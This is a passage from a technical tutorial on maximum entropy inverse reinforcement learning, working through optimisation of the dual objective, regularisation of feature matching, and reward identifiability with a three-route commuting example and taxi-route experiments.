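For the original three routes, without accidents, the update is θ ← θ + 1.5 − μ(θ), where μ(θ) is the model's mean number of motorway stretches. Starting from zero, it gives:

| Updates made | θ | Model's mean stretches | Dual objective | Distance from 0.834 |
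|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.099 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.320 | 0.930 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 1.421 | 0.907 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 1.462 | 0.903 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.796 | 1.481 | 0.902 | 0.038 |

Each update roughly halves the distance to the solution. The dual objective converges faster because, near the solution, its gap from the minimum value is proportional to the square of that distance. After three updates, the objective is within 0.002 of its minimum, 0.901, but the weight is still 9% too low. A stopping rule based on the objective alone may therefore leave noticeable errors in the weights.

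### The Hessian

How fast this converges depends on the curvature of g, which is given by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H(θ). Because g is J* minus a linear term, H(θ) is the rate at which the model's feature expectation changes with θ, and it doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, a small change in θ changes the probability of a trajectory at the relative rate φ(τ) − μ. Differentiating μ = Σ p_θ(τ) φ(τ) then gives

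H(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) (φ(τ) − μ)(φ(τ) − μ)ᵀ,

the covariance matrix of the trajectory features under the model. On the three routes it is a single number, the variance of the number of stretches. This is 0.667 at θ = 0, where the routes are equally likely, and 0.482 at the solution.

With random transitions, θ affects a trajectory's probability only through the actions. The gradient of log π_θ(a|s) is the feature advantage, which we can write as A_t(s, a), so the relative rate is now the sum of the feature advantages along the trajectory. The gradient of μ is the expected product of this sum and the trajectory's features. As with rewards, the features split into their mean, the sum of the feature advantages, and a transition-noise part. The mean contributes nothing because the advantages average to zero, and the noise contributes nothing because it is uncorrelated with them. Advantages at different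 steps are also uncorrelated, which leaves

H(θ) = Σ E[A_t A_tᵀ],

with the sum over time steps and the expectation under π_θ.

Each decision therefore contributes separately to the curvature. In the commute with accidents at θ = 1.272, the choice at home contributes 0.187 and the choice at the junction 0.126, for a total of 0.313. On mornings when C is closed, the junction contributes nothing because there is no choice to make there. The plain covariance of the features would overstate the curvature by 29% if used as the Hessian, because it also includes the randomness of the accidents.

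The covariance of a trajectory's summed feature advantages is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one demonstration provides about θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the Hessian equals the temperature times the Fisher information, so the two are equal at a temperature of 1. The inverse of the Fisher information, divided by the number of demonstrations, approximates the sampling variance of the maximum likelihood estimate.

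For the ten drivers on the original routes, this gives a standard error of 1/√(10 × 0.482), or about 0.46, though the approximation is rough with so few drivers. The fitted weight of 0.834 is therefore very uncertain, and the error of 0.076 remaining after three updates hardly matters in comparison.

### Step size and conditioning

Near the solution, each update multiplies the error in θ by about 1 − αH. On the routes with α = 1, this factor is 1 − 0.482 = 0.518, which is why the distance roughly halves. A larger step can be faster, but too large a step can prevent convergence. Gradient descent is sure to converge if α is below 2 divided by the largest curvature at any θ, which is 0.667 here, so any step size below 3 converges. With α = 5, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.24 and 1.95.

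With several features, the largest curvature limits the step size, and the smallest determines how long the search takes. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number. In the two-feature model of the routes, the curvatures at the solution are 0.522 and 0.138, so the condition number is 3.8. With α = 1, each update leaves 86% of the error in the direction of smaller curvature, so gaining one decimal place of accuracy there takes about 15 updates, compared with three or four in the single-feature model.

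The right step size also depends on the features' units. If each stretch is 5 km long and the feature is kilometres of motorway, the curvature is 25 times larger and a step size of 1 is much too large. The curvature can never exceed the squared length of the longest possible trajectory feature vector, so 2 divided by that square is always a safe step size, but it can be tiny. Snoswell and colleagues measured road features in metres for taxi trips of up to 29 km, which makes this safe step size less than one in a billion. Rescaling the features so that they vary by similar amounts usually helps a lot.

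A nearly deterministic demonstrator causes a different problem, because the curvature shrinks as the weights grow. If all ten drivers had taken C, the gradient at large θ would be about −e^(−θ). With a step size of 1, gradient descent would then bring θ to only about log k after k updates, so reaching 7 would take roughly 1,000. The curvature can also be exactly zero in directions that don't change the behaviour. If the features are achievable, the gradient is zero in those directions too, so gradient descent never moves along them.

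### Newton, quasi-Newton and other updates

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, or multiplies it by the inverse Hessian when there are several features. From θ = 0, the first step is 0.5/0.667 = 0.75. This falls short of 0.834 because the curvature drops as θ increases, but the second step reaches 0.832 and the third is correct to about five decimal places. Changing the units of a feature doesn't affect the path.

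Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on the third derivative limits how much the curvature can change between two weight vectors, which indicates how far we can trust a Newton step. If B is the largest possible length of a trajectory's summed feature advantages, then at a temperature of 1 the curvature in any direction changes by a factor of at most e^(B × distance between the vectors). On the routes B is 2, so the curvature at 0.834 could differ from the curvature at 0 by a factor of up to 5.3, though the actual factor is 1.4.

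Newton's method is computationally demanding because it needs the Hessian. Computing the Hessian requires the feature advantages, which take an additional backward pass for each feature, and then a sum of d × d matrices over every step, state and action, where d is the number of features. This is manageable for a few dozen features but impossible for millions.

Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from the changes in successive gradients. With one weight, this means drawing a straight line through the last two gradients and moving to the point where it crosses zero. Snoswell and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a standard quasi-Newton method that stores only a few recent gradients and can keep the weights within bounds. After an ordinary first step, the one-weight version is almost as fast as Newton's method on the routes:

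| Updates made | Gradient descent, α = 1 | Quasi-Newton | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.781 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

For a problem with exact gradients and a moderate number of features, a quasi-Newton method is usually the sensible default.

Exponentiated gradient multiplies each weight by exp(α(φ̃ − μ)) instead of adding to it. A weight can never change sign, and a weight of zero stays at zero, so a feature that might be good or bad needs both a positive and a negative weight. From θ = 0.5 with α = 1, the first three updates take the weight to 0.599, 0.677 and 0.733, which is slower than gradient descent from the same point. Exponentiated gradient has an advantage when there are very many features and only a few matter, because its worst-case guarantees worsen only with the logarithm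 of the number of features.

Stochastic updates replace the exact gradient with a noisy estimate. Sampling the demonstrations saves computation when each trip has its own destination. Each destination needs its own soft values, so updating after a few trips avoids planning for every destination at each update. If the demonstrations all share one planning problem, sampling them saves no computation, since φ̃ is a fixed average that we compute once.

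Another option is to replace the forward pass with trajectories sampled from the current policy. Sampling adds noise to the gradient, so in the routes example, with one sampled trajectory per update and α = 0.1, the weight would keep fluctuating around 0.834 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Averaging more samples or gradually shrinking the step size reduces the fluctuation. Sampling is more useful when the exact passes take too much computation, as they often do with neural-network rewards.

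### Exact gradients for the trajectory model

Snoswell and colleagues worked out an exact forward–backward algorithm for the 2008 model, which reweights whole trajectories. For each state and step, the algorithm computes a forward message and a backward message. The forward message is the total weight of all partial trajectories that end there, and the backward message is the total weight of all continuations from there. The probability of a transition is the product of the forward message, the transition's own weight and the backward message, divided by Z. With deterministic transitions, the backward message is the exponential of the soft value.

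When demonstrations differ in length, considering every possible length separately makes the amount of computation quadratic in L, the maximum length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding a dummy state that any trajectory can enter without reward and never leave. They use it to pad shorter trajectories to length L, which makes the computation proportional to |S|²|A|L. In their timings, this padding made learning about 10 times faster on a 4 × 4 grid world and about 100 times faster on an 8 × 8 one.

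They also show that the algorithms in the 2008 paper and in a 2010 revision of it (not the causal entropy paper) compute only approximate feature expectations, and the original authors confirmed this. The 2008 forward pass uses the true starting distribution and transition probabilities, whereas the trajectory model makes favourable starts and outcomes more likely. In the commute with accidents at θ = 1.272, the trajectory model's mean is 1.62 stretches. If drivers with the same action probabilities met closures at the true rate of one in five, the mean would be 1.51. The exact algorithm computes 1.62, which is correct for the trajectory model, but that model overstates the probability of favourable outcomes.

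The comparison used 50 demonstrations by an optimal policy in FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid world with random transitions. It measured inverse learning error, which is the true value an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, summed over all states. Over 50 repetitions, the exact algorithm's error averaged 55, against 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the revision. The exact algorithm also gave the demonstrations a much higher log-likelihood, −133 against −336 and −365. The likelihood result is less informative, since only the exact algorithm follows the true gradient of the trajectory model's likelihood.

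Even with many demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error on FrozenLake did not fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues trace this to the optimal policy, which reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they kept only the successful demonstrations, the error vanished. This is probably because a model that reweights outcomes treats bad luck partly as preference, which makes the unlucky episodes misleading evidence. A causal entropy model would not treat the failures that way, but the experiment didn't include one.

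### Taxi routes, from Pittsburgh to Porto

The first large application was the 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers by Ziebart and colleagues. Snoswell and colleagues repeated it with public data from 442 taxis in Porto. They fitted the GPS traces to a map of 292,604 road segments and 594,933 turns, and removed trips that were very short, extremely long, incomplete, circular or far from the city. This left 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. The 14 features measured the distance driven on roads with each number of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll status.

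Because each turn leads to one segment, a pass over 400 steps involves about 240 million turn-and-step combinations. A calculation that ignored this sparsity would be infeasible. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core machine, and evaluation on the training and test trips took about 60 hours.

The exact algorithm did best both on the share of the distance matched and on how closely the features of its predicted routes matched those of the recorded routes. Predicting the shortest route came second. The 2008 algorithm did no better than random weights, and both were worse than the shortest route by about a factor of ten in distance matched and a factor of 1,000 in feature error. The 2008 model matched 78.8% of the distance in Pittsburgh, so a failure this large can't be a general property of the algorithm. Transitions in the Porto network are deterministic, which rules out random road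 outcomes as the cause, but the starting points are random and the trips vary greatly in length. The Porto result is good evidence that exact gradients are practical on a city-sized network, but weaker evidence of how much the earlier approximation usually worsens results.

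## What if the features cannot, or should not, be matched exactly?

Gradient descent on the dual objective can reproduce the recorded average features only if some finite θ produces them. No finite θ does this when all ten drivers take route C. As θ grows, the predicted behaviour converges to "always C", but θ diverges, so there is no reward estimate. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) proves that the predictions converge in general for distributions over a finite set: if a sequence of weights brings the dual to its optimal value in the limit, the corresponding distributions converge to the solution of the primal.

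When transitions are random, the demonstrated feature average can by chance be higher than any policy's feature expectation. Suppose that an agent has only one available action, which wins a prize half the time, and that the only feature counts prizes. Every policy then has a feature expectation of 0.5, but if the single demonstration happens to be a win, φ̃ is 1. The policy has zero entropy because there is only one action, so J*(θ) = θ/2 and the dual objective is θ/2 − θ = −θ/2, which has no lower bound. Transition noise accounts for the whole difference between this objective and the action log-likelihood, which is 0 at every θ because the model gives the only available action a probability of 1.

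The commute with accidents has the same problem, since no policy there averages more than 1.8 stretches. Suppose drivers always head for the motorway and take C whenever it is open. Their recorded mean over ten separate mornings exceeds 1.8 if C is closed on fewer than two of them, which happens 38% of the time.

### When the dual has a finite minimum

To find the general condition, we can follow the dual objective in a fixed direction v, setting θ = kv and letting k grow. The soft value J*(kv) is at least k times the largest v·μ(π) that any policy π can reach, and it exceeds this by at most the largest possible causal entropy. Therefore

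g(kv) = k × (largest v·μ(π) − v·φ̃) + a bounded amount.

If some policy scores higher than the demonstrations in direction v, g eventually rises without limit. If every policy scores lower, g falls without limit, as with the prize. If the best policy ties with the demonstrations, g levels off, as it does when all ten drivers take C. A tie is harmless only when all policies score the same in direction v, because g is then constant along v.

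A finite minimiser exists exactly when every direction passes this test. Geometrically, φ̃ must lie in the relative interior of the achievable set, that is, inside the set and not on its edge. (If the set is flat, its interior is taken within the flat surface that contains it.) For the three routes, the recorded mean must be strictly between 0 and 2, or strictly between 0 and 1.8 with accidents. This restates, in terms of features, the earlier condition that some matching policy gives every available action a positive probability.

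Adding features makes the condition harder to satisfy. If a second feature marks route B and none of the ten drivers takes B, the weight on that feature goes to minus infinity, however the drivers divide between A and C. The same happens to the weight on any non-negative feature that is zero in every demonstration but positive under some policy. Dudík and colleagues found an extreme case when modelling where bird species live. Their features included one for every possible temperature threshold, such as "the temperature here is above 12 degrees". Matching all of these exactly restricts the predicted habitat to temperatures at which someone had recorded the bird.

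Even when an exact match is possible, it may not be desirable. If drivers choose by softmax with θ = 0.834, the mean of ten drivers has a standard deviation of 0.22. A recorded mean of 1.5 is therefore compatible with true means of 1.3 or 1.7, but the matching constraint rules out both. Dudík and colleagues point out that the true distribution almost never satisfies constraints taken from a sample.

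### From a price on mismatch to a penalty on weights

Instead of requiring μ(π) = φ̃, we can let the mismatch u = φ̃ − μ(π) differ from zero and charge a price U(u) for it, where U is a convex function. The relaxed primal problem is to

maximise H(π) − U(u) subject to u = φ̃ − μ(π).

With a multiplier θ for each feature as before, the Lagrangian is

L = H(π) + θ·μ(π) − θ·φ̃ + θ·u − U(u).

The policy and the mismatch now appear in separate terms, so we can maximise over each on its own. The best policy is still the soft-optimal policy for the linear reward θ·φ, and the terms that involve it come to J*(θ). The dual objective becomes

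g(θ) + U*(θ), where U*(θ) is the largest value of θ·u − U(u) over all u.

U*, the convex conjugate of U, is always convex, so the relaxed dual is convex too. The mismatch is linear in the occupancy measure, so the argument from Sion's theorem still applies, and the two optimal values are equal whenever some policy has a finite penalty.

With one feature, the standard relaxations work out as follows.

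- **Tolerance.** The mismatch is free up to ε and forbidden beyond it. The largest θu with u between −ε and ε is ε|θ|, so this is the penalty.
- **Squared error.** The price is u²/(2λ). The expression θu − u²/(2λ) is highest at u = λθ, where it equals (λ/2)θ².
- **One-sided constraint.** The model must average at least as much of the feature as the demonstrations, so u can't be positive. If θ is positive or zero, the largest θu is 0. If θ is negative, θu has no upper limit. The dual therefore has no penalty but requires θ ≥ 0. Requiring "at most as much" gives θ ≤ 0.
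- **Bound on the weight.** The price is R|u|. If |θ| is at most R, θu − R|u| is never above 0, and otherwise it has no upper limit. The dual is then the original one with |θ| restricted to at most R.

With several features, the penalties in the first two cases add up over the features, and each feature can have its own tolerance. Dudík and colleagues show that the penalties can also be combined: adding ε|θ| and (λ/2)θ² together corresponds to no penalty on a mismatch up to ε and a squared penalty on the excess.

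The slope of the relaxed dual must be zero at its minimum, except at a corner or a limit. This fixes the mismatch that remains:

| Treatment of the mismatch | Change to the dual | Size of the mismatch at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | None | 0 |
| Free up to ε | Penalty on the size of θ | Exactly ε, unless θ = 0 |
| Squared price | Penalty on θ squared | λ times the size of θ |
| Free on one side only | Sign of θ fixed | 0, unless θ = 0 |
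| Price R per unit | Size of θ at most R | 0, unless θ is at the limit |

With the squared penalty, the objective has a finite minimiser for any φ̃, achievable or not, because g can fall at most linearly while the penalty grows quadratically. The minimiser is also unique, so the penalty selects one of the weights that produce the same behaviour. A limit on the size of θ also guarantees a minimum, because it keeps the search in a bounded region. A tolerance guarantees one if some policy misses every recorded average by less than its tolerance. In the commute with accidents, the recorded mean of 2 is 0.2 above the highest achievable mean, so a tolerance of exactly 0.2 still sends θ to infinity, but any larger tolerance gives a finite weight. A sign constraint alone does not guarantee a minimum, because θ can still diverge in the permitted direction.

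With a squared penalty, the remaining mismatch u determines the weights, θ = u/λ. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) uses this relation to eliminate the weights from a related problem, in which the learner plays against an adversary who must match the demonstrated features. This leaves a quadratic problem in the adversary's state-action probabilities.

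A limit on the weights is useful when the constraints may be incompatible. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, predict how several players will behave in a new game from their behaviour in another. They constrain regret, the amount a player could gain by deviating from the predicted behaviour, and assume that low regret in the old game implies low regret in the new one. If this assumption is false, no prediction satisfies every constraint, so they allow each constraint to be missed by up to ν and subtract Cν from the entropy. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to ν to zero shows that the absolute values of the resulting weights add up to at most C.

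### The ten drivers again

Suppose first that all ten drivers take C. The model's mean falls short of 2 by (2 + x)/(1 + x + x²), where x = e^θ as before. With a tolerance of 0.2, the mean only has to reach 1.8, which requires x² − 4x − 9 = 0. The positive solution is x = 2 + √13, or about 5.61, so θ is about 1.72. With a squared penalty and λ = 0.1, the shortfall must equal 0.1θ, which gives a θ of about 1.82 and, by coincidence, a mean of about 1.82.

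Either weight is plausible given the data. At θ = 1.82, each driver takes C with probability 0.84, so all ten drivers take it about 18% of the time. An infinite weight would make that outcome certain, but we can't tell a strong preference from an infinite one with only ten choices.

For a recorded mean of 1.5, a tolerance of 0.2 lets the model stop at 1.3, and θ falls from 0.83 to about 0.47. For a mean of 1.1, equal use of the three routes already falls within the tolerance, since its mean is 1. It has the highest entropy of all, so θ is exactly 0. Here are the estimates side by side:

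| Recorded mean | Exact matching | Tolerance 0.2 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.1 | Weight at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 2 | infinite | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1 |

The tolerance sets small weights to exactly zero because ε|θ| has a corner there. A weight stays at zero unless the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to it exceeds ε in magnitude at that point. Small changes to the data or the tolerance therefore leave it at zero, and when there are many features, only a few have nonzero weights. The squared penalty has no corner, so it shrinks the weights but almost never makes one exactly zero.

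A one-sided constraint can also give a weight of zero, by ruling out the negative weight that exact matching would require. Suppose the recorded mean is 0.8 and the analyst, sure that nobody dislikes motorways, requires θ ≥ 0. Exact matching would give θ = −0.30. With the constraint, θ is 0 and the model's mean is one stretch, higher than the drivers' 0.8.

These changes need little extra computation. A squared penalty adds λθ to the gradient and λ to the curvature, so gradient descent no longer slows down as it did when all ten drivers took C. With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, each update near the solution removes about 29% of the remaining error. To allow a tolerance of ε, we can take the usual step and then move each weight towards zero by αε, stopping at zero if it would cross. With a recorded mean of 1.1, the first step takes θ from zero to 0.1, and the correction of 0.2 returns it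 to zero.

Dudík and colleagues developed an algorithm that changes only one weight per round, the one with the largest guaranteed improvement. The weights of features that don't matter may never be updated, which helps when there are very many features.

### Penalties as priors

With deterministic transitions, N times the dual objective is the negative log-likelihood of N demonstrations. Minimising the penalised dual is then the same as maximising

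likelihood × exp(−N × penalty).

If we read the second factor as a prior density for θ, up to a constant, the estimate is the most probable weight given the data, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. The penalty (λ/2)θ² corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/(Nλ). The penalty ε|θ| corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and density proportional to exp(−Nε|θ|). For ten drivers, λ = 0.1 gives a Gaussian with variance 1, and ε = 0.2 gives a Laplace density proportional to exp(−2|θ|).

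Altun and Smola (2006) prove the general result that maximum a posteriori estimation is a special case of the dual of approximate maximum entropy estimation in *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference via Convex Duality*. They also cover measures of randomness other than entropy.

In this reading, a fixed prior requires λ and ε to shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Keeping λ at 0.1 for a thousand drivers would amount to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a strong assumption that drivers hardly care about motorways.

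The most probable weight can also be a poor summary of the posterior. For the recorded mean of 1.1, the Laplace prior gives an estimate of exactly zero. But the prior is continuous, so the posterior probability that θ is exactly zero is itself zero, and the probability that θ is positive is about 60%. The zero estimate means that the evidence is too weak to justify a nonzero estimate under this penalty, not that drivers are probably indifferent.

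With random transitions, the dual objective is not the log-likelihood of a finite record, so interpreting the penalty as a prior is only approximate. In the prize example, the agent never made a choice, so the demonstration contains no evidence about its reward. The squared penalty still gives θ = 1/(2λ), or 5 at λ = 0.1, whereas adding the same penalty to the action log-likelihood gives θ = 0.

The commute with accidents gives a less extreme example. If all ten drivers find C open and take it, the penalised dual at λ = 0.1 gives about 2.66, while the penalised action likelihood gives about 1.86. The penalty makes the dual solvable, but the resulting estimate still counts part of the drivers' luck as preference.

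### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance should be about as large as the error in the recorded averages. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004), in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, studied this kind of relaxation and gave algorithms for it, and their 2007 article develops the full theory. The simplest rule in it uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a feature's total along a trajectory lies between 0 and 1, the average over N independent trajectories misses its expectation by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With n features, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/n, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ. Solving for ε gives

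ε = √(log(2n/δ)/(2N)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded average is then within ε of the demonstrator's true average. When this holds, the demonstrator's policy satisfies the relaxed constraints, so a lucky sample no longer makes the problem infeasible.

The same event gives a guarantee about predictions. Let L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ(E) be the dual objective with the demonstrator's true feature expectation in place of the recorded one. This is the expected log loss on new choices by the demonstrator. L and g differ by θ·(φ̃ − μ(E)), which is at most ε‖θ‖ in size, where ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. If θ̂ minimises the penalised dual and θ* is any other weight vector, then

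L(θ̂) ≤ g(θ̂) + ε‖θ̂‖ ≤ g(θ*) + ε‖θ*‖ ≤ L(θ*) + 2ε‖θ*‖.

The first step replaces L by g, the middle step holds because θ̂ is the minimiser, and the last step replaces g by L. So the estimate predicts almost as well as the best weights, provided those weights aren't too large. Dudík and colleagues prove this for distributions over a finite set. The proof only requires the data to enter the dual through a linear term, so it also works for sequential decisions with known transitions.

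The excess loss shrinks only as 1/√N, compared with 1/N in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for the unpenalised dual. But this guarantee requires no minimum sample size or assumption about curvature, and it allows more features than demonstrations. At 95% confidence, the tolerance needed for a thousand features is only 1.7 times that for one feature. For the 360 million weights of the Google Maps model, it would be only 2.5 times that for one feature, although ‖θ*‖ could be very large for that model.

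For the commute, Hoeffding's rule is very cautious. The number of stretches ranges from 0 to 2, which doubles the tolerance, so with ten drivers ε is 0.86 at 95% confidence. A recorded mean of 1.5 is then compatible with equal use of the three routes, so θ is 0. With a thousand drivers and the same mean, ε is 0.086 and θ is about 0.67. If the true weight is 0.834, the guarantee allows an excess loss of up to 0.14, but the actual excess is about 0.007.

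The rule is cautious because it assumes the worst possible variance. Dudík and colleagues also derive tolerances from each feature's variance in the sample. For a feature that occurs in 1% of 10,000 trajectories, their formula gives 0.0047 at 95% confidence, about a third of Hoeffding's 0.0136. In their experiments, they simplify it to

ε = β₀ × sample standard deviation / √N,

with the same constant β₀ for every feature. The ten drivers have a sample standard deviation of 0.71, so β₀ = 1 gives 0.22, close to the 0.2 in the example. This rule also removes the effect of units, since measuring a feature in kilometres instead of stretches rescales its tolerance to match.

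The simplified rule fails when all ten drivers take C. Their sample standard deviation is zero, so the tolerance is zero and θ diverges again. The full formula avoids this by adding terms to the variance, and these terms disappear only as N grows. With only ten drivers, they are so large that the tolerance is 1.55 stretches and the estimate is zero. In such cases a small minimum tolerance or a squared penalty is more practical.

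The experiments used records of four North American bird species, with between 198 and 1,850 sightings each. Dudík and colleagues fitted the model to at most half of the records, measured the log loss on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Some models used threshold features, with up to 58,064 for each environmental variable. For these models, the best β₀ was consistently close to 1, especially in the larger samples. The fitted model had sharp peaks around single sightings at β₀ = 0.01, but not at β₀ = 1.

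With a small set of smooth features, the best value varied between species and the benefit shrank as the sample grew. The experiments support tolerances of about one standard error when there are many flexible features, but they don't involve decisions or rewards.

The formulas above also apply when we minimise the divergence from a reference distribution instead of maximising plain entropy. Dudík and colleagues allow any reference distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, and the penalties stay the same. The formulas therefore also cover relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Snoswell and colleagues credit to Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011).

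If a squared-error bound suits the problem better, the tolerance can apply to the length of the whole mismatch vector. Dudík and colleagues' guarantee for this case weakens as the greatest distance between two feature vectors grows. It doesn't depend directly on the number of features, but adding n irrelevant features can increase that distance in proportion to √n, while separate tolerances for each feature grow only with √(log n). Separate tolerances therefore give the better guarantee when only a few of many features matter.

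### A weight for every state and action

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, apply the same construction to a much larger set of features. They let the cost of every state-action pair vary freely, which is equivalent to having one indicator feature for each pair. The feature expectation is then the occupancy measure itself. They add a convex penalty ψ on the cost function and prove that the policy obtained from the learned cost is the one that minimises

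−H(π) + ψ*(occupancy measure of π − occupancy measure of the demonstrator).

Here ψ* is the conjugate of ψ, just as the penalty on θ was the conjugate of the penalty on mismatch. Ho and Ermon start with ψ and derive the mismatch penalty ψ*, whereas the earlier derivation started with the mismatch penalty. The sign of the mismatch is reversed because costs are negative rewards.

If ψ is constant, the policy must match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon reject this in practice because a finite record of a large environment leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them, which corresponds to giving them infinite cost. Their theorem for constant ψ assumes that a best cost function exists, but none does if the demonstrator reaches a state and never takes one of the actions available there. The reason is the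 same as for the ten drivers who all take C.

Restricting the cost functions to a bounded set removes this problem and leads back to feature-based methods. If the costs are weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the penalty is the Euclidean distance between the two feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces the same distance, but without the entropy term. If the weights are instead non-negative and sum to 1, the penalty is the largest amount by which the learner's expectation exceeds the demonstrator's on any single feature. Each feature is then a cost, so the learner incurs no penalty for doing better than the demonstrator on one of them.

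### Bias against variance

A penalty pulls the estimate towards zero whether or not the true weight is near zero. In return, it reduces the effect of sampling error. For one weight, let Δ again be the error in the recorded average and H the curvature at the true weight θ*. Treating the curvature as constant, the condition that the mismatch equals λθ gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (Δ − λθ*)/(H + λ).

The term with λθ* is the bias, and the term with Δ is the random error. If the true weight is 0.834, the curvature is 0.482 and the variance of Δ is 0.482/N, which leads to these approximate errors:

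| Drivers | λ | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.038 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

With ten drivers, the penalty reduces the total error by about an eighth. The approximation understates the benefit, because in about 0.8% of samples all ten drivers take C and the unpenalised estimate is infinite. With a thousand drivers, the same λ triples the error, because more data reduce the random error but not the bias.

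In this approximation, λ = 1/(Nθ*²) gives the smallest mean squared error. This λ shrinks as 1/N, as it would under a fixed Gaussian prior, and corresponds to a prior with variance θ*². Penalties chosen to satisfy worst-case guarantees shrink only as 1/√N. Hoeffding's tolerance for a thousand drivers corresponds to a Laplace prior with a scale of about 0.012, which nobody would hold about drivers before seeing any data. The tolerance protects against the worst case but adds more bias than a typical case needs.

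The bias matters less for imitation than for interpreting the reward. By Abbeel and Ng's bound, a tolerance of 0.2 adds at most 0.4 to the loss if a stretch is worth 2. But with that tolerance, a recorded mean of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.47 instead of 0.83, and anyone who uses this weight to predict how drivers would respond to a motorway toll will underestimate how much they value the motorway.

The best λ depends on the unknown θ*, so analysts usually choose λ by fitting on part of the data and measuring the log loss on the rest. Dudík and colleagues show that, over all possible settings, penalizing the length of θ and penalizing its squared length produce exactly the same set of solutions, and that the argument extends to a limit on the length. If held-out data determine the setting, the choice among the three affects only the computation, and the squared penalty is usually the easiest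 because it is smooth. When transitions are random, the held-out score should be the action log-likelihood, because the dual objective would give a better score to a large weight whenever the held-out drivers happened to be lucky with the traffic.

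## What does the global optimum reveal about the expert's reward?

The global minimum of the dual objective doesn't reveal which reward the demonstrator has, because many different rewards can produce the same fitted behaviour. The objective is convex, so a search for θ cannot end in a bad local optimum, and the entropy makes the fitted behaviour unique in every state the agent can reach. Held-out choices can show how well a fitted reward predicts behaviour, but not whether the demonstrator has that reward.

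### One behaviour in every reachable state

Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ both minimise g. The slope is zero at both, so both soft-optimal policies match the recorded features. For any matching policy and any θ, the policy's causal entropy equals g(θ) minus its accumulated divergence from π_θ. The entropy of the soft-optimal policy for θ₁ is therefore g(θ₁), because its divergence from itself is zero. The same entropy also equals g(θ₂) minus the policy's divergence from the soft-optimal policy for θ₂. Since g(θ₁) = g(θ₂), that divergence must be zero, so the two policies choose every action with the same probability in every state they reach.

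A soft-optimal policy visits every state that any policy can reach, so the two can differ only in states that are unreachable from the given starting points. For example, if every recorded trip starts in a suburb with no road to a certain toll bridge, the weight on crossing the bridge can take any value, so the fit gives no guidance about drivers who live near it.

### Weights that change nothing

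Let ξ be a change in the weights, which adds ξ·φ(s, a) to the reward for each action. The curvature of the dual in the direction ξ is the sum over steps of E[(ξ·A_t)²], where A_t is the feature advantage. This is zero exactly when ξ·A_t(s, a) = 0 for every action in every reachable state, which means that no choice the agent makes affects how much of the extra reward it can expect. Here are some examples of these flat directions:

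- Duplicate features. If each motorway stretch is 5 km long and the model counts both stretches and kilometres, only the weight on stretches plus five times the weight on kilometres affects behaviour. For the ten drivers this sum is 0.834, and every way of splitting it fits equally well. The shortest weight vector gives 0.032 to stretches and 0.160 to kilometres, a ratio that reflects only the units.
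- Constants. A reward of 3 for reaching the office favours no route. A reward of 3 per decision does favour some routes in the two-junction commute, because A takes one decision and the others take two.
- Luck. Drivers can't influence the weather, so a weight on rainy mornings has no effect on their choices.

With random transitions, the recorded average of a feature like rain can differ from its expectation. The dual objective then slopes in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour, which is why the weight diverged in the prize example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour handle this by projecting the weights onto the directions that do affect behaviour before computing the loss.

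### Potential shaping

Apart from rewards in unreachable states, every flat direction is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Choose any number ψ_t(s) for each state and step, with ψ equal to zero after the last step, and add

u_t(s, a) = ψ_t(s) − Σ P(s′|s, a) ψ_{t+1}(s′)

to the reward. The effect is like a refundable deposit. In the two-junction commute, setting ψ to 4 at the second junction and 0 at home charges drivers 4 for taking the approach road to the motorway, then pays them 4 at the junction whether they take B or C.

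To prove that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, work backwards from the last step. Suppose that shaping has raised the next soft value, V_{t+1}(s′), by ψ_{t+1}(s′) in every state. This is true after the last step, where both are zero. The value of an action is its reward plus the expected next soft value, so Q_t(s, a) changes by

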